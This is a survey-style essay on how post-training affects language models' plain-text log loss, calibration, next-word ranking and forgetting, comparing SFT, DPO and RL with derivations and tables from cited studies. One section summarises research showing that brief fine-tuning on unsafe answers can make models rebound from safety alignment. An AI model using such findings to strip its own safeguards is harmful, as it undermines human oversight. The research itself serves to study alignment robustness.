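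In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its log loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. They argue that base models tend to be calibrated because pretraining would already have made such easy improvements. Preference training and most reinforcement learning don't minimise log loss, so they needn't make these improvements.

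Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even at one billion parameters or fewer. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning stayed close to the base model, while the version also trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated.

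*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) credits the finding that post-training harms calibration to several earlier works, including Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 study and OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. The paper's own contribution is to separate the effect of training from that of the chat template. It tests six pairs of recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The averages below come from its results for each model.

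| Version | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.2% |
| Post-trained, without chat template | 19.3% |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 22.0% |

Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points from the first row to the second, but the post-trained models' probabilities were much less reliable. The increase in calibration error varied widely between models. Without the template, the error rose from 5.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2% to 38.4% for Gemma 3 4B.

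*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards similarly makes models overconfident in wrong answers.

The temperatures needed to correct this can be high. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 80%. This temperature minimises calibration error, not log loss, and applies to a single token that expresses a choice. It would probably be far too high for a newspaper article, where the model is right to be nearly certain of many tokens because they are parts of words or required by grammar.

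This is a general weakness of the temperature test. The test applies one temperature to every position in a document, so it can't correct a model that is severely overconfident in a few places and accurate elsewhere.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give an extreme case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the raw scores of the top two options differed by more than 14 nats. Producing a 70/30 split from a 14-nat gap would require a temperature of about 17, and ordinary text sampled at that temperature would be nonsense.

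The same model wrote down the requested distributions almost perfectly when asked to describe them. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average error was 0.03 for written descriptions and at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one choice at a time. They take this as evidence that the knowledge survives post-training, but in these tasks the prompt stated the probabilities, so the model only had to repeat them.

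Their survey experiment is better evidence, because the prompt did not contain the answer. For 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's written estimate of how Americans responded had an error of 0.22. When it answered as 100 different people, one at a time, the error was 0.46. So a post-trained model can have information about how people vary without that information showing up in its token probabilities. This still makes compression worse, because the encoder uses only the token probabilities.

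### Ranking the next word

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes their order. So if post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, the correct word would keep its rank, even if the amount of sharpening differed from one position in the text to the next.

Li and colleagues checked this with a guessing game named after Claude Shannon. The model ranks candidates for the last word of a narrative passage from Lambada by score, and the result is the number of wrong guesses ranked above the right one.

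| Llama 2 | Wrong guesses, base | Wrong guesses, Chat | Exact match, base | Exact match, Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.62 | 9.99 | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 70B | 6.18 | 8.64 | 67.6% | 66.5% |

The average number of wrong guesses rose by 31% for the 7B model and 40% for the 70B model. Overconfidence alone cannot explain this. The two models also seem to have got worse in different ways. The 7B chat model's first guess is right much less often than its base model's. The 70B chat model's first guess is right almost as often as its base model's, so most of its extra wrong guesses probably come from passages that the base model also found hard, where the right word now ranks lower.

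A few passages with very bad rankings can shift an average like this a lot, and Li and colleagues played the game with only one family of models on one dataset. The result also doesn't show why the order changed. A chat model that treats a story as a user's message could rank the story's last word badly even if it had lost none of its ability to predict stories.

Post-training can also drastically change the order of a model's answers by probability in simpler settings. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes the exact probability that models give each answer when choosing a number from 1 to 30. One base model gives its highest probability, 0.178, to 17. Its instruction-tuned version gives 0.993 to 15 and almost nothing to 17. Raising the temperature would spread the probability out again but could never make 17 the most likely answer.

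### The wrong kind of document

Li and colleagues, who found that assistants predict their own text especially well, also measured how certain those predictions are. An RLHF model generating text gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7, whether the text came from the model or a person.

On human text, by contrast, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models by one measure. Li and colleagues counted how many tokens in the vocabulary had a probability above one in 100 million, and the RLHF models had slightly more. This measure is crude because it mainly reflects very unlikely tokens, and a model could have more of those and still be overconfident about the tokens it ranks highest. But the result is a reason not to assume that the overconfidence seen in chat answers carries over to documents. If an assistant is about as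 uncertain as its base model on a news article and still has a higher loss, much of its probability must be going to the wrong tokens.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in newer models. It compared seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogues. Base models assigned about the same perplexity to human turns as to their own turns. Instruction-tuned models assigned very low perplexity to their own turns and much higher perplexity to human turns.

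Kang and colleagues explain this by treating a base model as a mixture of many possible authors. The words so far in a text make some authors more likely than others, and the model's predictions shift accordingly. They argue that post-training largely fixes the author as the assistant, whatever the context contains.

The mixture idea makes it possible to calculate how much a wrong first impression could cost. Suppose an assistant still contained the base model's predictions D(x) for ordinary documents, but mixed them with predictions A(x) for chats and gave the documents only a small weight w:

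Q(x) = w D(x) + (1 − w) A(x) ≥ w D(x)

Taking logarithms shows that the assistant would need at most log2(1/w) more bits than the base model for the whole document, however long it is. With a weight of one in a thousand, that limit is about 10 bits. After a few sentences of a news story, almost all the weight would have moved to the document predictions, because the chat predictions would have fitted the text so badly.

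DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model loses 42 nats (61 bits) per excerpt relative to its base model. A wrong initial guess about the type of text could cause a loss that large only if the chat model started by assigning a probability of less than one in a billion billion to the text being an ordinary document. A mistake that the model corrects as it reads is therefore not a credible explanation for most of this loss. The context explanation holds only if the model never fully corrects the mistake, for example if it keeps assigning some probability to ending its turn after every sentence of a long article.

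The position-by-position comparison that would reveal a false start could also distinguish forgetting from a persistent bias towards chat. The bias would worsen predictions wherever an assistant would normally stop, add a heading or change its tone. Forgetting should worsen them most where they depend on particular knowledge or an unusual style.

Another approach is to tell the model what it is dealing with. The available results suggest that this recovers little, although none of them comes from plain text:

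- Kang and colleagues instructed the post-trained models to continue each conversation as the human user, and the gap in perplexity remained. Those models received instructions in a chat prompt while the base models received the bare dialogue, so the format may account for some of the difference.
- Removing the chat template made Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' models behave slightly more like base models, but it undid only about a sixth of the rise in calibration error.
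- Jang and colleagues tried naming the model's bias, giving it examples and having it follow a sampling algorithm. The error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52 across all eight prompts that asked for one choice at a time.

Context has some effect on the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models the same question and answer, with the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. One of their measures of confidence was the probability a model gives to the answer being true, which averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. An opening that looks like a real web page or newspaper might therefore recover some of the lost likelihood. To test this fairly, one would give the base and post-trained models the same opening and score only the text that follows.

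### Training on plain text again

If neither temperature nor context closes the gap, the remaining difference could be due to forgetting. Li and colleagues trained each base model and its RLHF version further on text from the same source as the test documents, then scored both again. The RLHF versions still had higher perplexity, even on the instruction and chat datasets.

They conclude cautiously that recovering the ability is "not trivial". They don't report how many tokens of further training the models received, and the result could depend heavily on that number. If the gap halved with every 10 million tokens, for example, half of it would remain after 10 million tokens and about a thousandth after 100 million. With unlimited plain text, almost any model of the right size would eventually catch up, including one that started with random weights. Closing the gap would therefore not prove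 that the ability had been there all along.

The speed of recovery is better evidence, provided it is compared with how quickly a model that never had the ability learns it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) makes this comparison using small models fine-tuned until they could no longer predict stories containing a plot twist. These models and a control that had never seen a twist during pretraining were then given the same training on such stories. The fine-tuned models learned to predict the stories from far fewer examples than the control and reached a lower final loss, so they had kept something useful in their weights even though their behaviour no longer showed it.

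These two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared their model with one that had never lost the ability, while the story experiment used one that had never had it. An assistant could easily fall between the two, with most of the base model's knowledge intact but some real damage. Plotting bits per byte against the number of retraining tokens for the base model, the assistant and a control that lacks the relevant knowledge would show where it falls. The learning rate also matters, because a low rate can make a recoverable ability look lost and a high rate can cause new forgetting.

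### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models should return easily to their pretraining behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression.

They treat a model as a compressor that has to encode several datasets with limited capacity. Each dataset is a tree whose branches are possible continuations, weighted by how often they occur. The model bases its code on the combined tree of all the datasets, which it can represent only down to a certain depth. The combined weights are averaged in proportion to dataset size, so a large pretraining corpus D₁ dominates a small alignment dataset D₂.

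Now add a third dataset, D₃, that is much smaller than D₂. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the compression rate on the alignment data changes faster than the rate on the pretraining data by a factor of order

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, a little extra fine-tuning disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the corpus. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, since the same pull stretches the weaker one further. Dataset size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence corresponds to how far it stretches.

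The proof assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. Real post-training comes after pretraining and often includes no pretraining text, so the training loss does not weight the older data by its size. The spring rule, taken literally, also implies that alignment should barely affect a model's predictions on its vast pretraining corpus. This is hard to reconcile with measured increases in loss on ordinary text, such as the 22% increase for Seed-OSS.

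Ji and colleagues' first experiment tested whether models resist moving away from their original distribution. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, training the second checkpoint on the first's outputs gave a loss of 0.159, while training the first on the second's outputs gave 0.202.

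The consistency is striking, but some of the differences are tiny, the smallest being between 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two training runs also use different texts, so the entropy of the text doesn't cancel as it does when two models score the same document. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, inverse alignment will have a lower loss whether or not the model is returning to its earlier behavior.

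In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues looked for a rebound by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews from IMDb in one version, and safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset in the other. Models trained on more positive examples lost their positive behaviour faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data (from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens).

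These results show that a small amount of training can undo some effects of fine-tuning, so the earlier behaviour was at least partly hidden rather than erased. They give little evidence about whether the same is true of predicting plain text. Ji and colleagues scored the outputs with a sentiment classifier and a safety model, and a model can go back to writing hostile film reviews without getting better at predicting a physics paper. Their negative examples also directly opposed the earlier training, whereas training on ordinary documents would have to restore a broad range of predictions at once.

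The rebound that Ji and colleagues found is compatible with the remaining gap that Li and colleagues found, because an assistant's loss on plain text could fall quickly during the first few steps of retraining and then level off slightly above the base model's. To tell whether the gap is temporary or permanent, researchers would need the full retraining curve, measured in bits per byte on documents that neither model has seen.

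## Which training methods cost most, and why

Every stage of post-training changes the same weights, so measuring the finished assistant can't show which stage made it worse at predicting text. The stages differ in which responses they make more likely, and in which other outputs become less likely as a result.

### How each method moves probability

Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt: A with a probability of 50%, B with 30%, C with 15% and D with 5%. Only B and D are correct.

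Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of responses written by a person or another model. If the example response is always D, the loss keeps falling until D has all the probability, even if B is just as correct. At each position in the text, training raises the raw score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. These changes are therefore largest where the model gives the example's token a low probability.

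DPO works on pairs. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

−ln σ( β [ ln (π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − ln (π₀(y_w) / π₀(y_l)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training changes the loss only by changing the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If people prefer D to A, lowering both to 4% raises the ratio of D to A from 0.1 to 1 and reduces the loss, even though D becomes less likely. The other 92% of the probability goes to other responses, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on how it is divided among them.

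On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own responses, weighted by their reward. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the simplest version amounts to discarding the wrong responses and training on the rest. The correct responses, B and D, then gain probability in proportion to how often the model already produces them, and in the ideal case they end up at 86% and 14%.

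We can compare the results by encoding each new model's responses with the original model's code. Compared with a code built for the new model, this takes log2(1/0.35), or 1.5, extra bits for the ideal RL result and log2(1/0.05), or 4.3, for the SFT result. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, for rewards of 0 or 1, no other model that is always correct is closer to the original by this measure than the ideal RL result. It also proves that policy-gradient training, the standard form of RL for language models, converges to this closest solution under conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

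A model can be close to the original in this sense and still compress text very badly. A and C now have zero probability, so encoding a text that contains either would take infinitely many bits. The KL penalty in RLHF prevents this extreme case.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the penalty, training maximises the following quantity for each prompt x:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over responses y from the model in training, r is the reward, and β sets the price of drifting from the starting model. To find the best π, write the reward as β ln exp(r/β) and put everything under one logarithm:

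J(π) = −β E[ ln ( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one over all responses. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z(x)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The optimum is the starting model with every response reweighted by exp(r/β). DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π*/π₀) + β ln Z, and Z cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, leaving the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss.

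The formula also gives the effect on compression. Taking logarithms, the extra code length of a response under π* compared with π₀ is

extra bits = log2 Z − r / (β ln 2)

Z is the starting model's average of exp(r/β), so it can't be larger than exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. It follows that

extra bits ≤ (r_max − r) / (β ln 2)

This limit is for the whole text, however long it is.

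Suppose 10% of the starting model's continuations earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.25. Then exp(1/0.25) is 54.6, and Z is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 54.6, or 6.36. Each unrewarded continuation becomes 6.36 times less likely, so encoding it takes log2 6.36, or about 2.7, more bits. Each rewarded one takes 3.1 fewer bits. The table repeats the calculation for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| β | Total probability of rewarded continuations | Extra bits for an unrewarded one | Upper limit |
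|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 25.5 | 28.9 |

These are small amounts for a long document. ByteDance's Seed-OSS assistant needs about 0.59 bits per token more than its base model, or about 600 bits over a 1,024-token excerpt. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula would allow an increase that large only if β were below about 0.0024. Reweighting by reward under an ordinary KL penalty can't explain a total that grows with every token.

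However, the formula applies only to responses to prompts used in training, and only once training has reached the exact optimum. It doesn't apply to text without a prompt, such as a newspaper article. The starting model π₀ is also usually the product of SFT, so the limit doesn't include any amount by which SFT had already worsened text prediction.

Many recent recipes leave out the KL term, which removes even this limited guarantee. For example, the RL stage of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models uses about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

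Post-training can damage the prediction of text outside its training prompts only through shared weights. The weights it adjusts to improve an answer about chemistry also help to predict the next word of a novel, and nothing in the loss preserves that ability. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) studies this in artificial worlds simple enough that the ideal predictions are known exactly. After 5,000 steps of post-training, some of the information that small networks had learned in pretraining accounted for up to 1,000 times less of the variation in their internal states. Even so, in transformers trained without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), the information needed for next-token prediction stayed at least 90% as easy to read out as before. The paper attributes the erosion that did occur to drift in shared weights.

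### Distance from the starting model

If the harm comes through shared weights, a method that reaches its goal with a smaller change should do less harm. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained one set of models by SFT, using correct answers from two larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, as the examples for mathematics and chemistry. They trained the other set by GRPO, a form of RL that generates a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the rest of the group. GRPO normally has a KL penalty, but they switched it off.

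They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT with RL at the same accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting by the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. RL improved on the new tasks with almost no loss on these benchmarks, whereas SFT's gains came with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small improvement from SFT came with a steep drop in benchmark scores.

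Running enough experiments on language models to find the cause would have been too expensive, so the researchers built a toy version. They trained a small network to take an image of a handwritten digit and output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much worse it later became at that task.

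A network that gives each of the five even digits a 20% probability already solves this task perfectly. SFT with "0" as the label for every even number still forces the network to move the other 80% onto "0", with no gain in accuracy. RL doesn't force this shift, because it rewards every even digit equally.

In the toy network, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence on the new task, whether training used RL or SFT with different labels. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The R² was 0.80 for total variation distance and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

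KL(π₀ ‖ π) was the divergence that best predicted forgetting. It measures the extra bits needed to encode the starting model's answers with the fine-tuned model. The loss in prediction on plain text can be measured the same way, using human documents instead of the starting model's answers. The experiments therefore suggest that a model that has become worse at predicting its old answers on one task will also have become worse at other things.

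Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct distribution closest to the starting network's for each picture and used it to generate SFT labels. This "oracle" SFT caused even less forgetting than RL, but they could calculate the oracle distribution only in the toy setting. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also caused about as little forgetting as RL itself, so the choice of training answers seems to matter more than whether the algorithm is SFT or RL.

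A test of four methods on the chemistry task separated two features of RL, training on the model's own answers and learning from wrong ones. GRPO does both. A simpler method trained only on the model's own correct answers and forgot as little as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares right and wrong answers from outside sources, forgot more, as SFT did. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from using answers generated by the current model, not from learning from mistakes.

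They also compared how the original and fine-tuned models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs internally, which comes closer to testing plain text than any benchmark does. On a scale where 1 means the representations are arranged identically, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models with similar accuracy scored 0.56. SFT therefore probably disturbed the processing of ordinary documents more than RL did, although similar representations don't guarantee similar next-word probabilities.

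### Where the KL rule weakens

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL in four Llama and Qwen assistants. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They averaged the change in score on the other tasks, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. The answers used for SFT came from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points, and a negative drop means the average score on the other tests rose.

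| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

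SFT can do much more damage than RL. After SFT on the Countdown puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero. After RL on the same puzzle, it was 42.0%.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that RL's advantage comes from on-policy data, but they are less convinced that distance from the starting model explains it. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 in the two smaller models. Squaring it gives 0.27, which isn't directly comparable with the R² of 0.71 because that figure comes from a curved fit to different experiments.

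Some individual results clearly break the rule that a larger KL divergence means more forgetting. SFT on Countdown moved Llama 3.2 1B about 20 times as far in KL divergence as training on MMLU did, yet the MMLU training caused more forgetting. Differences in answer length between tasks may partly explain this, since KL divergence adds up over a response. But the rule can also fail within one task. In training on MMLU, SFT on the 1B model's own correct answers gave a divergence of 39 and a drop of 34.6 points. SFT on answers from the 70B model gave a larger divergence, 48, but a smaller drop, 28.9 points.

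The result for SFT on the model's own answers also fits the theory poorly. Generating answers from the starting model and keeping the correct ones samples exactly from the closest correct distribution, so SFT on those answers should come near the oracle. Instead, it caused severe forgetting, probably because Chen and colleagues used at most five answers per prompt and trained on them twice, so the model could fit those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them. The small models also had a fairly high learning rate. Lowering it reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the task less well.

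Refreshing the answers during training, as RL does continuously, helped more. When Chen and colleagues generated a new set from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, SFT on those answers matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting.

RL forgets less than SFT, which is surprising given their objectives. SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a response that the target contains. RL with a penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which can stay small even if the model ignores part of the target. One would therefore expect RL to abandon old abilities more readily.

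Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two bell curves, one for the old ability and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, RL did forget slightly more than SFT, reducing the overlap with the old ability by 0.70 compared with 0.64. When the model had two curves, RL moved one to the new task and left the other nearly intact, while SFT reduced the old overlap by 0.12. The two-curve model is probably the better analogy for a language model, which has many separate abilities. However, RL also began to forget in this simulation when the new task was further from the model's starting point.

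### SFT against DPO

Preference training has done less damage to benchmark results. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants, the largest with 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They measured changes with 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and instruction following.

SFT caused the most forgetting in both fields. In a control experiment under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO, relative to the original assistant. Applying DPO after SFT recovered some of the loss. GRPO, which Thede and colleagues tested on medium-sized models in the legal field, resembled DPO on average.

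Some of the 12.7% reflects a change in how models respond. Gemma models' responses became 39% shorter after SFT on legal data, and *CapTrack* counts this as forgetting. Shorter answers may annoy users, but they don't imply that a model has become worse at predicting text such as novels.

DPO's good result also seems to depend on the details of the training setup. SimPO, which has a similar loss but no frozen reference model, forgot as much as SFT in *RL's Razor*, where its preferred answers came from the SFT data. The order reverses for calibration. The Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested became overconfident after DPO, not after SFT. A ranking of methods by benchmark scores may therefore not hold for likelihood.

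### Why outside examples do damage

Within SFT, a small share of the tokens may cause most of the harm. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these tokens "confident conflicts", where the model is nearly sure of one token but the training example contains another. In their example, a picture of a football, the model predicts "ball" but the label is "truncated icosahedron". Text the model generates itself contains few such tokens, because the model rarely samples tokens it assigns very low probability.

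A pilot experiment excluded from the loss any tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token). Forgetting on the experiment's benchmarks almost disappeared.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the large gradients that these tokens produce, but the size of a single step is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose the model gives "ball" a probability of 99% and the label's first token 0.01%. SFT pushes the label's score up with a strength of nearly 1 and the score of "ball" down with a strength of 0.99. If 20 tokens, including the label, had 5% each, SFT would push the label's score up with a strength of 0.95 and each of the others down with a strength of 0.05. The gradient on the scores is about 1.4 times as large in the first case. But it also falls on one prediction that pretraining had strongly supported,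 and the push has to continue for longer, because raising the label to 50% means shifting its score by 9.2 nats relative to the others, compared with 2.9 in the second case.

Diao and colleagues then tried a gentler version that weights each token's loss by the model's uncertainty. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average drop on three general benchmarks shrank from 4.6 points to 1.0, with almost no change in the mathematics gain. For GLM4-9B, the drop shrank only from 6.0 to 3.9, so confident conflicts probably aren't the only cause. Most of Qwen's original drop came from a single test of Chinese pronouns, while its MMLU score barely changed.

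A related explanation is that the labels stay fixed while the model changes. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B through 5,000 steps of SFT on math problems.

| Step | Loss on held-out solutions | Mathematics accuracy | Science questions (ARC-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 62.4% | 45.2% |

Khan and colleagues argue that the model develops its own correct ways of solving problems, while SFT keeps training it toward the wording of the one reference solution. They take the late rise in held-out loss as a sign of this growing mismatch and a major cause of forgetting. Their figures only partly support this, because two thirds of the decline on science questions happened in the first 1,000 steps, while the held-out loss was still well below its starting value. The late rise does show that a model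 can answer more questions correctly while becoming worse at predicting written solutions, even in the subject it is being trained on.

### Longer pretraining makes models more fragile

The damage also depends on how much text the model was pretrained on. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B after instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

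*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker form of this effect in models trained from scratch. Pretraining 1-billion-parameter models on more than 80 billion tokens did little to improve their performance after post-training, and past 160 billion, some scores on unfamiliar reasoning tasks fell. Long pretraining also seems to affect how models behave after SFT. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that heavily pretrained OLMo-2-1B models gave markedly different outputs depending on which of two datasets researchers used for SFT.

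All of these results concern small models and their answers to questions. Qi and colleagues tested language modelling only before SFT, so their tests don't show whether log loss on plain text rises more in heavily pretrained models. But if a model's weights have become easier to disturb, its predictions of ordinary text would probably get worse too.

### How much of the loss comes from reinforcement learning?

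Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger compression losses in recent assistants to RL, but RL does less damage than SFT in the controlled experiments, which measured something different.

Yuan and colleagues compare finished models, and the newer ones differ in more than their use of RL. They also tend to have had longer pretraining, which may make them more fragile, and some were trained on very large SFT datasets.

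The controlled experiments are limited too, because they measure benchmark scores. RL can leave those intact while narrowing the range of responses, a kind of change that raises log loss. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of the model's answers to mathematics problems fell from 2.45 to 1.35 after RL, though SFT lowered it further, to 0.85. Qi and colleagues found that after about four passes of RL, the share of correct answers kept rising while the number of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell.

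Shenfeld, Chen, Thede and their colleagues also began with models that were already assistants. They measured the damage from teaching an assistant one more skill, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured the damage from making an assistant in the first place. Comparing methods at equal accuracy on a narrow task also favours the one that changes the model least. A developer who runs RL for much longer, on many tasks and with no KL penalty, may change the model a lot. RL could therefore do less damage per unit of improvement and still cause much of the total damage in a heavily trained reasoning model.

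The limited stage-by-stage evidence suggests that SFT causes most of the rise in loss. Oyama and colleagues found that it accounted for about two thirds of the rise in DeepSeekMath and nearly all of it in DeepSeek-Prover. Both are specialised models, and both had SFT before RL, so SFT may already have caused damage that RL would otherwise have done.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that post-training made models worse, on average, at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the decline happened during SFT, and the responsible weights were in the early layers. Those layers process every input, including plain documents, so the same changes could also affect text prediction, but the experiment measured answers to a question, not the likelihood of the texts.

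We found no controlled measurement of average plain-text loss after each post-training stage. The closest is an experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They made a second version of OLMo 2 1B that had seen certain extra documents late in pretraining, then put both models through the official SFT, DPO and RL stages. They scored raw documents without a chat template, which is necessary for measuring how much worse a model has become at predicting text.

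Banaei and colleagues tested whether a model shows traces of a document it has seen once. A single exposure raised the document's log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token relative to a matched document, and 89% of that advantage survived post-training. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't simply wipe out what a model learned from particular texts. It doesn't show the average damage to prediction, because any loss that post-training causes on both documents cancels out in the comparison. They plan to release the log-probabilities for every token, and subtracting one stage's figures from the next would give the average damage for this model.

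Olmo 3 would allow a still better test, because its developers released the 7B base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL. They also released "RL-Zero" models, made by applying RL directly to the base model. Scoring the same new documents with all of these models would show how much each stage adds to the loss, and whether RL adds more or less when SFT hasn't come first.

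## What else gets worse, and what does not

A higher log loss on ordinary documents directly harms anyone who uses a model to compress them. Most people use models for other things, so the higher loss matters to them only if something they rely on also gets worse. Studies of base models give some reason to expect that it will.

### Compression and task scores in base models

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It also measured how well the models compressed recent text from each area, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding and research papers for mathematics. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a Pearson correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Compression alone predicted a model's average score to within about three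 percentage points.

The correlation between benchmark scores and compression was much weaker when the text did not match the skill being tested, as with mathematics scores and compression of web pages, or knowledge scores and compression of code. The Qwen models also did better on mathematics than their compression predicted, probably because their pretraining data included some of the benchmark material.

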